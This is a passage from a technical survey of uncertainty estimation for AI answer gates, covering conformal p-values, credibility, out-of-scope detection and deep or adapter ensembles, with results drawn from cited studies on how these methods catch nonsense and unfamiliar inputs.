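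With α = 0.01, all 100 images of random noise got an empty set. An ordinary confidence threshold would have rejected the noise too, because Inception-v4's top label, "kite", had an average probability of only about 0.08.

Abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock were a better test. With α = 0.5, all 11 got an empty set, whereas Inception-v4 assigned seven of them a label such as "ant", "poncho" or "spider web" with a probability above 0.5. A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got an empty set at α = 0.55. ImageNet has no label for boxing, and Inception-v4's top label was "volleyball", with a probability of 0.38.

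These values of α are very high. At α = 0.5, the sets omit the right label for about half of all ordinary images. The sets were empty for 25% of ordinary images and contained 2.7 labels on average. With α = 0.7, nine of the first 20 images in ImageNet's validation set got an empty set, including a bakery, a grey whale and a sea snake. The method can reject noise while rejecting almost no ordinary images, but the settings that rejected the paintings and the boxing match also rejected many ordinary images.

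The method also has trouble with small changes to a familiar image. Hechtlinger and colleagues used two standard techniques to alter 200 images just enough to make another network mislabel them. With α = 0.25, the prediction sets contained the false label for 68% of the images with one technique and 72% with the other. The sets usually contained the right label as well, which at least indicated some uncertainty. Attacks aimed at a particular false label required larger changes, and those images mostly got empty sets. A question with a false premise may be more like the slightly altered images, since replacing one name in a sensible question can leave it without an answer.

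### The conformal p-value

The method needs similar examples for each label, which a language model's questions do not provide. Multiple-choice questions with the answer "option B" may have nothing else in common, and most free-text answers are right for only a few questions. A developer can instead treat all ordinary questions as one class and test whether a new question belongs to it.

The test needs a score s(x) that is higher for stranger questions. One possibility is how improbable the question's own words are under the language model, averaged over its tokens. The developer computes the scores s₁, …, sₙ of n ordinary calibration questions, which don't need answers. The conformal p-value of a new question x is then

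p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose only two of 99 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is then (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, so a gate that abstains whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less would abstain.

By the ranking argument, this gate rejects at most 5% of questions that are exchangeable with the calibration questions, because only the five highest of the 100 scores give a p-value of 0.05 or less. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, the p-value is always above 0.05, so the gate would never reject a question.

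The gate has no guaranteed rejection rate for nonsense. If the score were a random number, the gate would reject only 5% of nonsense, the same as for ordinary questions. With the score based on improbable words, a random string of characters would probably get the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, and be rejected. A question about an invented treaty consists of ordinary words, so 40 of the 99 calibration questions might score at least as high. Its p-value would then be 0.41, and the gate would let it through.

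A low p-value doesn't mean that a question is probably nonsense. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are nonsense, and the test rejects 80 of them along with 5% of the ordinary questions, which is 495. Only 14% of the questions it rejects are nonsense.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a developer tests many inputs against the same calibration set. The 5% false-alarm rate, like coverage, is only an average over possible calibration sets, so Bates and colleagues give a stricter p-value that allows for a set with a higher rate. They also derive a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so the developer can choose a threshold after seeing the scores.

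They also proved that conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejected inputs that are ordinary. The standard procedure sorts the p-values of m questions and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the target rate. It then rejects the k questions with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 questions and q = 0.1, rejecting 20 of them requires 20 p-values of 0.002 or less, which are possible only with at least 499 calibration questions. Rejecting only one question requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration questions.

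### Confidence and credibility

When there are several possible labels, a conformal method can compute a p-value for each one by scoring how badly the input fits that label and comparing the result with the calibration scores. The prediction set then contains every label whose p-value is above α.

Many applications need a single label, so the program returns the one with the largest p-value. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* reports two measures of uncertainty with that label, confidence and credibility. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. It is the highest confidence level 1 − α at which the prediction set contains only one label. Credibility is the largest p-value, and the set becomes empty once α reaches it.

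The table shows how these measures could look for three photographs given to a cat-and-dog classifier whose score is based on p(x | y).

| Photograph | p-value of "cat" | p-value of "dog" | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 0.60 | 0.01 | 99% | 60% |
| A blurred animal that could be either | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% | 50% |
| A bus | 0.02 | 0.01 | 99% | 2% |

The program returns "cat" with 99% confidence for the bus, just as it does for the typical cat. Confidence is high whenever the second-best label fits badly, including when every label does. Credibility distinguishes the bus from the typical cat. At α = 0.05 the prediction set for the bus is empty, but a program that has to return one label doesn't show this unless it also reports the credibility.

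A gate could therefore require high confidence and a credibility above, say, 0.05. The credibility requirement would reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs. For an ordinary input, the right label has a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and credibility is at least as high as that p-value.

Credibility is useful here only because the score measures how well the photograph fits each label. With the score 1 − p(y | x), the answer about the invented treaty had a credibility of 80%.

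### A test based on the model's uncertainty

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, applied conformal p-values to language models, to filter out questions for which a calibration set is unsuitable. Their score is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

u(x) = −Σ p_o log p_o

Here p_o is the probability of option o, or the share of sampled answers that choose it. If a question's entropy is unusually high compared with that of the calibration questions, the system declines to answer. Otherwise, it produces a prediction set in the usual way.

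Wang and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, using up to 500 questions from each of 14 subjects. In one experiment, they calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology questions, aiming for prediction sets that omit the right answer at most 28% of the time. On mathematics questions, the sets omitted it 83% of the time without filtering and 15% of the time with filtering.

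They also tried a stricter version, which counts a calibration question only if that question's prediction set contains the right answer. This can only lower the p-values, so the system declines at least as many questions. With this version, the error rate was within the limit for every pair of subjects.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions the system declined, so their results don't show how useful it would be. When they calibrated the stricter version on psychology or biology, every question it did not decline in other subjects got a set with one answer, and in most subjects all of those answers were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model would not do this well on all the questions in a hard benchmark, so the filter probably kept mainly the easier ones.

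The test also doesn't prove that the usual guarantee applies to the questions that pass. A p-value above the threshold shows only that the entropy isn't unusually high. Even when all the questions come from one subject, those that pass have lower entropy on average than the calibration set, so the two groups are no longer exchangeable.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on other subjects but not on nonsense. It would miss over-confident answers to nonsense. If the model names the same country in all 50 samples when asked about an invented treaty, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Every calibration question then scores at least as high, so the p-value is 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same entropy even when nearly all the answers to one are wrong and most answers to the other are right.

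*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate with a similar weakness. The gate compares several answers with one another and discards the unusual ones, so it can't detect a made-up claim that appears in all of them.

### A test that switches off neurons

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that each specialise in one field of medicine. EYE-LLaMA answers questions about eye diseases, and MentaLLaMA analyses social media posts for signs of mental illness. On other medical questions, EYE-LLaMA mostly gave made-up answers, and MentaLLaMA tended to relate its answers to mental health.

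Gupta and colleagues' score uses dropout, which switches off some of a network's neurons. They expected a specialised model to store knowledge about its own field more redundantly, so that its answers there would survive the loss of more neurons. They define dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the answer. The nonconformity score is one minus this fraction.

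To measure it, they take the 30 most active neurons in a layer and switch off five more at a time. After each step the model answers again, and GPT-4o judges whether the answer's meaning has changed. They do this in an early, a middle and a late layer, which gives three p-values. The combined p-value is twice their average. The doubling is necessary because the three can depend on one another in unknown ways. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give a combined p-value of 0.04.

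The unfamiliar inputs were questions about COVID-19 and multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The AUROC for separating them from questions in the model's own field was 0.83 for COVID-19 and 0.91 for the exams with EYE-LLaMA, and 0.95 and 0.96 with MentaLLaMA. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues tested each model on the other's data, and the AUROC was 0.93 for MentaLLaMA and 0.82 for EYE-LLaMA. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit for EYE-LLaMA, but sometimes exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at the more lenient settings.

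The test may have succeeded partly by detecting the format of the exam questions, which are all multiple-choice, instead of their subject. Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions change more easily when neurons are missing. About 41% of the eye questions whose answers changed after the loss of ten neurons were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after the loss of 50.

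For EYE-LLaMA on the COVID-19 questions, the early layer's raw score had an AUROC of 0.53, but the p-value computed from it had an AUROC of 0.77. This is puzzling because a p-value ranks questions in the same order as its score, so the two figures should be almost equal. Some answers never changed, and treating those cases differently might explain part of the gap.

Gupta and colleagues did not test nonsense either, since all the unfamiliar questions had answers. Their method counts a question as familiar if the answer stays the same even after the removal of all 30 neurons in all three layers. This happened for only 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, but the method might also count a nonsense question as familiar if the model's answer to its false premise doesn't change. The test also needs a lot of computation, because it can take 18 extra runs of the model for each question, in addition to GPT-4o's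 judgments.

### Unusual questions that deserve an answer

A test for unfamiliar inputs also rejects some sensible questions. Using a conformal p-value limits how often this happens to a chosen rate, but only for questions from the same source as the calibration set. The limit does not cover sensible questions asked in an unusual way.

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They built gates to reject requests outside the scope of a service, such as a shop's assistant. They calibrated each gate only on in-scope requests and compared several scores computed from a language model's activations. The table shows two of them. The distance score measures how far an input's activations are from the average for familiar inputs, relative to their usual spread. The linear classifier is trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

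| Familiar inputs | New inputs | AUROC, distance | Rejected, distance | Rejected, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | 0.84 | 0% | 40% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.99 | 92% | 94% |
| Supported banking requests | Unsupported banking requests | 0.70 | 18% | 4% |
| Supported banking requests | The same kinds of request, reworded | 1.00 | 100% | 13% |
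| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 5% | 6% |

Both scores rejected inputs from a very different source and rarely rejected new inputs from the familiar one. On the sentence pairs, however, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.84 and rejected nothing. This can happen because the gate's threshold lies near the top of the familiar scores. If every new input scores higher than 84% of the familiar ones but lower than the remaining 16%, the AUROC is 0.84, yet a threshold that only 5% of familiar inputs exceed catches none of the new ones. A developer therefore can't work out from Gupta and colleagues' AUROCs how many unfamiliar questions a gate would catch at a given threshold.

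The banking results show that rejecting whatever looks unusual can block valid requests. Li and colleagues had a language model reword supported requests without changing their meaning. The distance score rejected all of the reworded requests, which the service should have handled, but only 18% of the unsupported ones. Adding reworded requests to the calibration set would reduce the false alarms but also raise the threshold, so the gate would reject even fewer unsupported requests.

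Davis suspected the same confusion in GPT-3, which called some meaningful but unusual questions nonsense. An unsupported banking request is meaningful but, like a fluent question with a false premise, is worded much like requests the system should answer.

Weak tests can still detect a change in the traffic as a whole. Li and colleagues' method keeps a running score E that starts at 1, rises with every rejection and falls with every acceptance. If the gate rejects 5% of ordinary requests, the developer could multiply E by 4 after each rejection and by 0.84 after each acceptance. As long as the traffic stays ordinary, E then doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

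If the gate starts to reject 18% of requests, E would typically reach 20 after about 28 requests. In the experiment with unsupported banking requests, the distance score triggered such a warning in 76% of the simulated streams, although it let 82% of the individual requests through. A developer who gets a warning can collect new calibration questions or reweight the old ones. The running total does not help detect a single nonsense question among thousands of ordinary ones.

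## Why would several classifiers disagree where one is over-confident?

When an input is unlike any of a classifier's training examples, those examples don't settle which label it should get. The label then depends partly on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights. This dependence isn't visible from a single classifier, which gives one label, often with high confidence. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, here trained from different starting weights. Its members should agree on familiar inputs but may give different labels to unfamiliar ones. Disagreement is the part of the ensemble's uncertainty that comes from its members predicting different things.

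### Building a deep ensemble

Researchers have combined neural networks to improve accuracy since at least 1990. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the combination to measure uncertainty. Their recipe needs little change to ordinary training:

1. Choose one network design and make M copies of it, usually five.
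2. Give each copy its own random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. Training usually minimises the loss −log p(y | x), where y is the right label.
4. For a new input, run all the copies and average their probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

An answer gate can use the highest of these pooled probabilities as its score.

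Many older ensemble methods train each member on a different random sample of the data. If the sample is as large as the original set and allows repeats, it contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Neural networks usually do better with more data, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their results worse. Random starting weights and a random order of examples gave the members enough variety.

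The loss depends only on predictions for the training examples, and it pushes every member of the ensemble towards the right label on them. The members therefore tend to agree on similar inputs too. The loss does not make them agree on inputs unlike the training examples, so the boundaries between labels can differ between networks there.

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Members of an ensemble of such networks can still predict different labels for that input. If three of five predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the pooled probability of "cat" approaches 0.6, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 abstains. If all five predict "cat", the pooled probability approaches 1, as it would with a single network.

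### Doubt within members and disagreement between them

A pooled probability of 0.5 can mean that every member is unsure, or that the members are sure of different answers. Entropy, the measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, separates the two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average entropy of its members' predictions plus their disagreement, D, which is zero if all the members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) uses D to measure the diversity of an ensemble.

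The table shows this calculation for two members and two possible answers. Entropy is in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Pooled | Total entropy | Average within members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
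| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

When half the members give an answer a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05, each member's prediction has an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits. The pooled prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the remaining 0.71 bits are due to disagreement between the members.

Suppose a gate releases an answer only if the pooled confidence of two classifiers reaches a threshold of 0.9. If both classifiers give each of two answers 0.5, the gate would have abstained with either classifier alone, so the ensemble adds nothing. If the classifiers are sure of opposite answers, the gate would have released an answer from either one alone. Pooling makes it abstain, because the disagreement reveals uncertainty that neither classifier's confidence shows.

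The distinction also affects what the system should do after abstaining. When two ensemble members both give a probability of 0.5, they may have correctly learned that the question is ambiguous, and the system could ask the user what they meant. Disagreement between members suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer, so "I don't know" is a better reply and more training data might help.

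The two parts are usually called aleatoric uncertainty (within members) and epistemic uncertainty (disagreement). The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, July 2026) cautions that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the type of model and the information it receives. It also reports the criticism that D can be small when members are unsure but lean in different directions. In the 0.70 / 0.30 example, the members prefer opposite answers, yet D is only 0.12 bits.

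### Dogs, digits and unknown classes

The early tests used image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then showed them pictures of letters. Every available label is wrong for a letter, much as every direct answer to a nonsense question is wrong. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of its pooled predictions on letters rose.

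Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation than an ensemble because it uses one network, which it runs many times with random dropout. In a comparison of the two methods, a network trained on digits and run with Monte Carlo dropout still labelled some letters as digits with near certainty. The results were similar when the networks were trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles.

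In a larger test, they trained networks only on the dog pictures in ImageNet and then showed them pictures of other things. Larger ensembles were again more uncertain about the unknown pictures. They reported these results as histograms rather than rejection rates, so it is hard to tell how many of the other pictures a gate would have caught.

One experiment tested digit classifiers on a mix of digits and letters. Only predictions above a confidence threshold were accepted, and any label given to a letter counted as an error. With Monte Carlo dropout, many of the accepted predictions were wrong even at high thresholds, while the deep ensemble did much better.

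### Growing distortion and unfamiliar text

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much broader comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths, to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten classes. The distorted images kept their correct labels, so the researchers could measure calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence.

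The table gives this error in percentage points across the distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile. The recalibrated network uses a temperature chosen on undistorted images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, recalibrated | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
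| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

All methods got worse as distortion increased. On CIFAR-10, recalibrating one network worked almost as well as the ensemble in the median case, but it helped less under heavy distortion because the temperature suited only familiar images. The ensemble had by far the lowest errors in the upper quartile. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

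Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested them on posts about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble's predictions had consistently higher entropy on posts about the other topics than on familiar ones. This is encouraging for an answer gate, because a post about an unknown topic can look much like a post about a known one.

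A test with DNA was less encouraging. The researchers trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did best, but if it had answered only when its confidence was 0.9 or more, over 35% of its answers would still have been wrong. In the researchers' test with digits and letters, most methods confidently labelled the letters as digits.

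### Different starts and small variations

Training several networks takes several times as much compute as training one, so researchers have looked for ways to get an ensemble from a single training run. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether the networks produced this way differ enough from one another.

Training can be pictured as moving downhill on a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The landscape has many valleys, and *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that networks with different random starts reliably end up in different ones. Two networks in different valleys can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Methods that take less compute than training several networks mostly vary the weights within one valley.

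Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. They took five networks from each method and measured disagreement on the same principle as D:

| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps away from one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
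| Noise along the main directions in which the weights had recently moved | 0.087 |
| Noise added to each weight separately | 0.034 |

Separate training runs disagreed more than twice as much as any of the variations that took less compute. Fort and colleagues point out that averaging similar predictions doesn't reduce over-confidence. In further tests, they found that random starting weights added more variety than a random order of examples.

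Later attempts to save money have had the same difficulty. In one method, the members share most of their weights and each has only a small adjustment of its own. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence that these members behave almost identically and are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This is a serious problem for large language models, because even one training run is very expensive.

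### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether disagreement explains these results. An ensemble's uncertainty can rise on unfamiliar images because each member's own uncertainty rises. If disagreement provides a separate warning, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones for which the members' own uncertainty is the same.

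Abe and colleagues tested this with 13 ensembles of five networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images had the same classes as the training data but came from other collections or were distorted. The members disagreed more on these images overall, but among images on which they were equally unsure on average, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The differences were at most a few per cent or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore provided almost no evidence that an image was unfamiliar beyond what the members' uncertainty showed.

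They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of images with the same classes. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for much the same images. The correlation between their gains on individual images was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set, about what one would expect from two equally good ensembles.

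Abe and colleagues studied 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and ensembles followed the same pattern, even when they mixed different network designs. The researchers still recommend ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve performance, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. But they warn against using disagreement between an ensemble's networks to measure uncertainty when there are no right answers to check it against.

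Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found a different result with a larger network. Doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. However, the comparison with an ensemble of ten networks was uneven, because doubling the filters only about quadruples the number of weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many.

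All of Abe and colleagues' unfamiliar images had a correct label among the known classes, so the experiments don't show what happens when no label is correct. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this with photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared pairs of networks trained on ImageNet with larger single networks of the same design. Adding a second network of the same size reliably reduced the share of these photographs accepted as familiar, while enlarging a single network did so only sometimes.

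This is good evidence that ensembles help, but not that disagreement does. Xia and Bouganis detected the unknown photographs by averaging the two networks' uncertainty scores, and ignored the differences between the networks' predictions. Their result is therefore compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding, because a second network can make the score more reliable even if disagreement contributes nothing.

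Xia and Bouganis also measured the benefit for a gate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. With the error among answers held at 5%, one network of a common design (ResNet-50) answered 54.2% of the time and a pair answered 57.5%. Running the second network only when the first one's score was close to the gate's threshold achieved almost the same rate, 57.0%. This increased the average computation by about 20%, compared with 100% for always running both.

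### Pooling can make confidence too low

Averaging tends to lower confidence. This helps when the members are over-confident, but it can do harm when they are well calibrated.

Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence, are each right 80% of the time, and make mistakes independently. If both say "yes", the pooled confidence is still 80%. But both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so when they agree they are right 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of the time. The ensemble is therefore under-confident even though both members are calibrated.

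Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved that for questions with two possible answers, if all the ensemble members are calibrated on average and at least two of them differ, the average of their predictions is under-confident. The effect grows as the members differ more. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached the same conclusion from theory and experiments.

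Rahaman and Thiery tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images. The order in which they pooled and recalibrated the networks made a large difference:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 points |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 points |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 points |
| Ensemble of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 points |
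| Ensemble, recalibrated after pooling | 78.4% | 3.4 points |

Pooling improved the over-confident networks but made the recalibrated ones badly under-confident. The developer should therefore pool the predictions first and then adjust the result with a single temperature chosen on held-out examples. Without this adjustment, a gate may withhold many right answers because their pooled confidence is below its threshold.

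Fredsgaard and Schmidt extended the idea to other choices in training. They found that choosing the temperature and when to stop training based on the whole ensemble's performance generally worked at least as well as choosing them for each member separately. To choose them for the whole ensemble, the developer has to keep some examples out of every member's training data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest a compromise in which the members' held-out sets overlap only partly.

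Recalibration barely changes how the gate ranks questions. With two possible answers, a single temperature leaves the ranking by confidence unchanged, so a nonsense question that ranked above a sensible one still does. Recalibration also works only for inputs like those in the held-out set. Rahaman and Thiery found that their ensembles became more over-confident on images further from the training data.

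### When every member makes the same mistake

Training a deep ensemble does not force its members to disagree about a particular strange input. If five members each picked one of two labels at random, all five would agree only one time in 16. Real members share the same design and training data, so their mistakes are not independent.

In the letters test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. The networks had all learned to classify a vertical stroke only as a 1. A fluent question with a false premise could likewise lead every member to the same wrong answer.

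A developer can add a term to the loss that rewards an ensemble's members for differing. Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that researchers disagree about whether this is necessary or useful, especially for large models. Members can also learn to differ in ways that don't improve their predictions on new data. The term can act only on the inputs used in training, so it may not make members differ on kinds of nonsense that the developer didn't expect.

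An ensemble also has no coverage guarantee of its own. The developer can use the pooled probabilities as scores in split conformal prediction, but the guarantee then comes from the calibration set.

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, deep ensembles are still the standard against which researchers judge other ways of measuring a classifier's uncertainty, but their advantage over a single network narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated. Based mainly on image tests, Gillis and Trappenberg also rate some single-network methods as about as good as ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data and need only one run of one network.

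## Do ensembles of language models disagree when they are wrong?

Few developers would train a large language model five times to build a deep ensemble. Even storing the copies is a burden, since LLaMA-13b takes up 25 GB on disk and, with 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

Researchers therefore look for disagreement using methods that need less computation. They attach several small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to one model. They run one model several times with random neurons switched off, or sample several answers from it. They also ask the same question of models that different companies have already trained.

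| Method | What differs between the answers | Extra training | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | All the weights | Four more full runs | Five answers, from five full models |
| Five adapters on one model | A small added set of weights | Five short runs | Five answers, from one model in memory |
| Dropout, five runs | Which neurons are off | One short run | Five answers, from one model in memory |
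| Ten samples grouped by meaning | The random choice of tokens | None | 11 answers and up to 90 short comparisons |
| Panel of five existing models | Weights, and often data and design | None | Five answers, from five full models |
| Second model as a checker | Weights, and often data and design | None | One answer, which the second model reads once |

### Adapters and dropout

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W of the trained model unchanged and adds a correction:

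W + αBA

Here α is a constant, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain about 82,000 numbers. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and every adapted model initially makes the same predictions as the original.

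Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters for LLaMA-13b on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Each adapter took up 30 MB and loaded in 0.1 seconds, while the full model took about 6 seconds to load. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters.

The ensemble was still over-confident when there was little training data. On CommonsenseQA, with 8,741 training questions, it was right 83% of the time and had a calibration error of 6 percentage points. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with only 411 training questions, it was right 41% of the time and had a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

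Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble's confidence could separate familiar questions from questions on other subjects. In some tests the AUROC was about 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. They suspect that questions on a new subject aren't unfamiliar to a model that can answer them, and the model's accuracy on the new subjects did rise during training. If they are right, the failure would be harmless when confidence is used to decide whether to give an answer, but the results give no reason to expect the ensemble to detect nonsense.

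Running one adapter five times with dropout was only marginally better than a single run, while five separate adapters did much better. Gupta and colleagues had more success with dropout in medical models, but they used it to detect unfamiliar subjects instead of wrong answers.

Changing the order of the training examples made the adapters vary more than changing their random starting values did. Fort and colleagues found the opposite for image networks trained from scratch. The difference is plausible because adapters on the same model all start from the same predictions.

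### Visible and shared errors

Even models from separate training runs can make the same mistakes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a language model's avoidable error an ensemble can reveal.

They start from the model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, and for an ensemble it splits into two parts:

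average loss of members − unavoidable loss = (average loss of members − loss of the pool) + (loss of the pool − unavoidable loss)

The first part on the right is the spread, the amount the members gain when the ensemble pools their predictions. It appears as disagreement among the members and is zero if they all predict the same thing. The second part is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake that all the members share. Comparing the members with one another cannot reveal this error.

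Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly pool predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescaling, so that the probabilities again sum to one. The spread at any point in a text then depends only on the members' predictions. For two members with predictions p and q it is

spread = −log Σ_y √(p(y) q(y))

Suppose one member gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The sum is 2 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.436, so the spread is 0.83. If both members give 0.95 to the wrong option, the sum is 1 and the spread is zero, even though each member has a loss of −log 0.05 = 3.0.

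They calculated the spread for 72 sets of public models with 7 million to 671 billion parameters. Some sets contained models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Others paired similar models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of about the same size. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training.

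Larger models disagreed less. The spread fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.118 and 0.200 in the public families. Making the models ten times as large therefore reduces the spread by 24% to 37%. More training data made little difference after an early phase, and neither did more preceding text.

The shared part fell faster, by about 42% to 53% for a tenfold increase in size (exponents of about 0.24 to 0.33). Disagreement therefore revealed a larger share of the error as the total error shrank. The table shows this for Delphi, a family with three separately trained models at each size. The loss is in natural-log units per byte of text, and the spread is corrected for the small number of members.

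| Parameters per model | Average loss | Spread | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.551 | 0.023 | 10.6% |
| 3.4 billion | 0.492 | 0.019 | 12.0% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Even for the largest Delphi models, about 86% of the reducible loss did not show up as disagreement within the ensemble. Extrapolating the fitted trends to public model families with a trillion parameters suggests that 17% to 33% would show up.

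These shares also depend on the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows. The table assumes 0.334, the lowest loss that any tested model achieved. The visible share grows with model size for any value from 0.260 to 0.334, the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. If the value were below about 0.14, the visible share would shrink with size in all the public families. The fall in the spread doesn't depend on the unavoidable loss.

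### Chess games and chemical formulas

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the measurements on four specialised kinds of text: records of chess games, strings that describe molecules, folk tunes in a text notation, and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. The spread was generally higher than on web text, sometimes several times as high. It still fell with model size roughly as a power law, at a rate that varied between the four kinds.

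This is encouraging for an answer gate, because an ensemble should disagree more on unusual inputs. But the models may have seen such text in training, and a chess game, unlike a nonsense question, has a real next move to predict.

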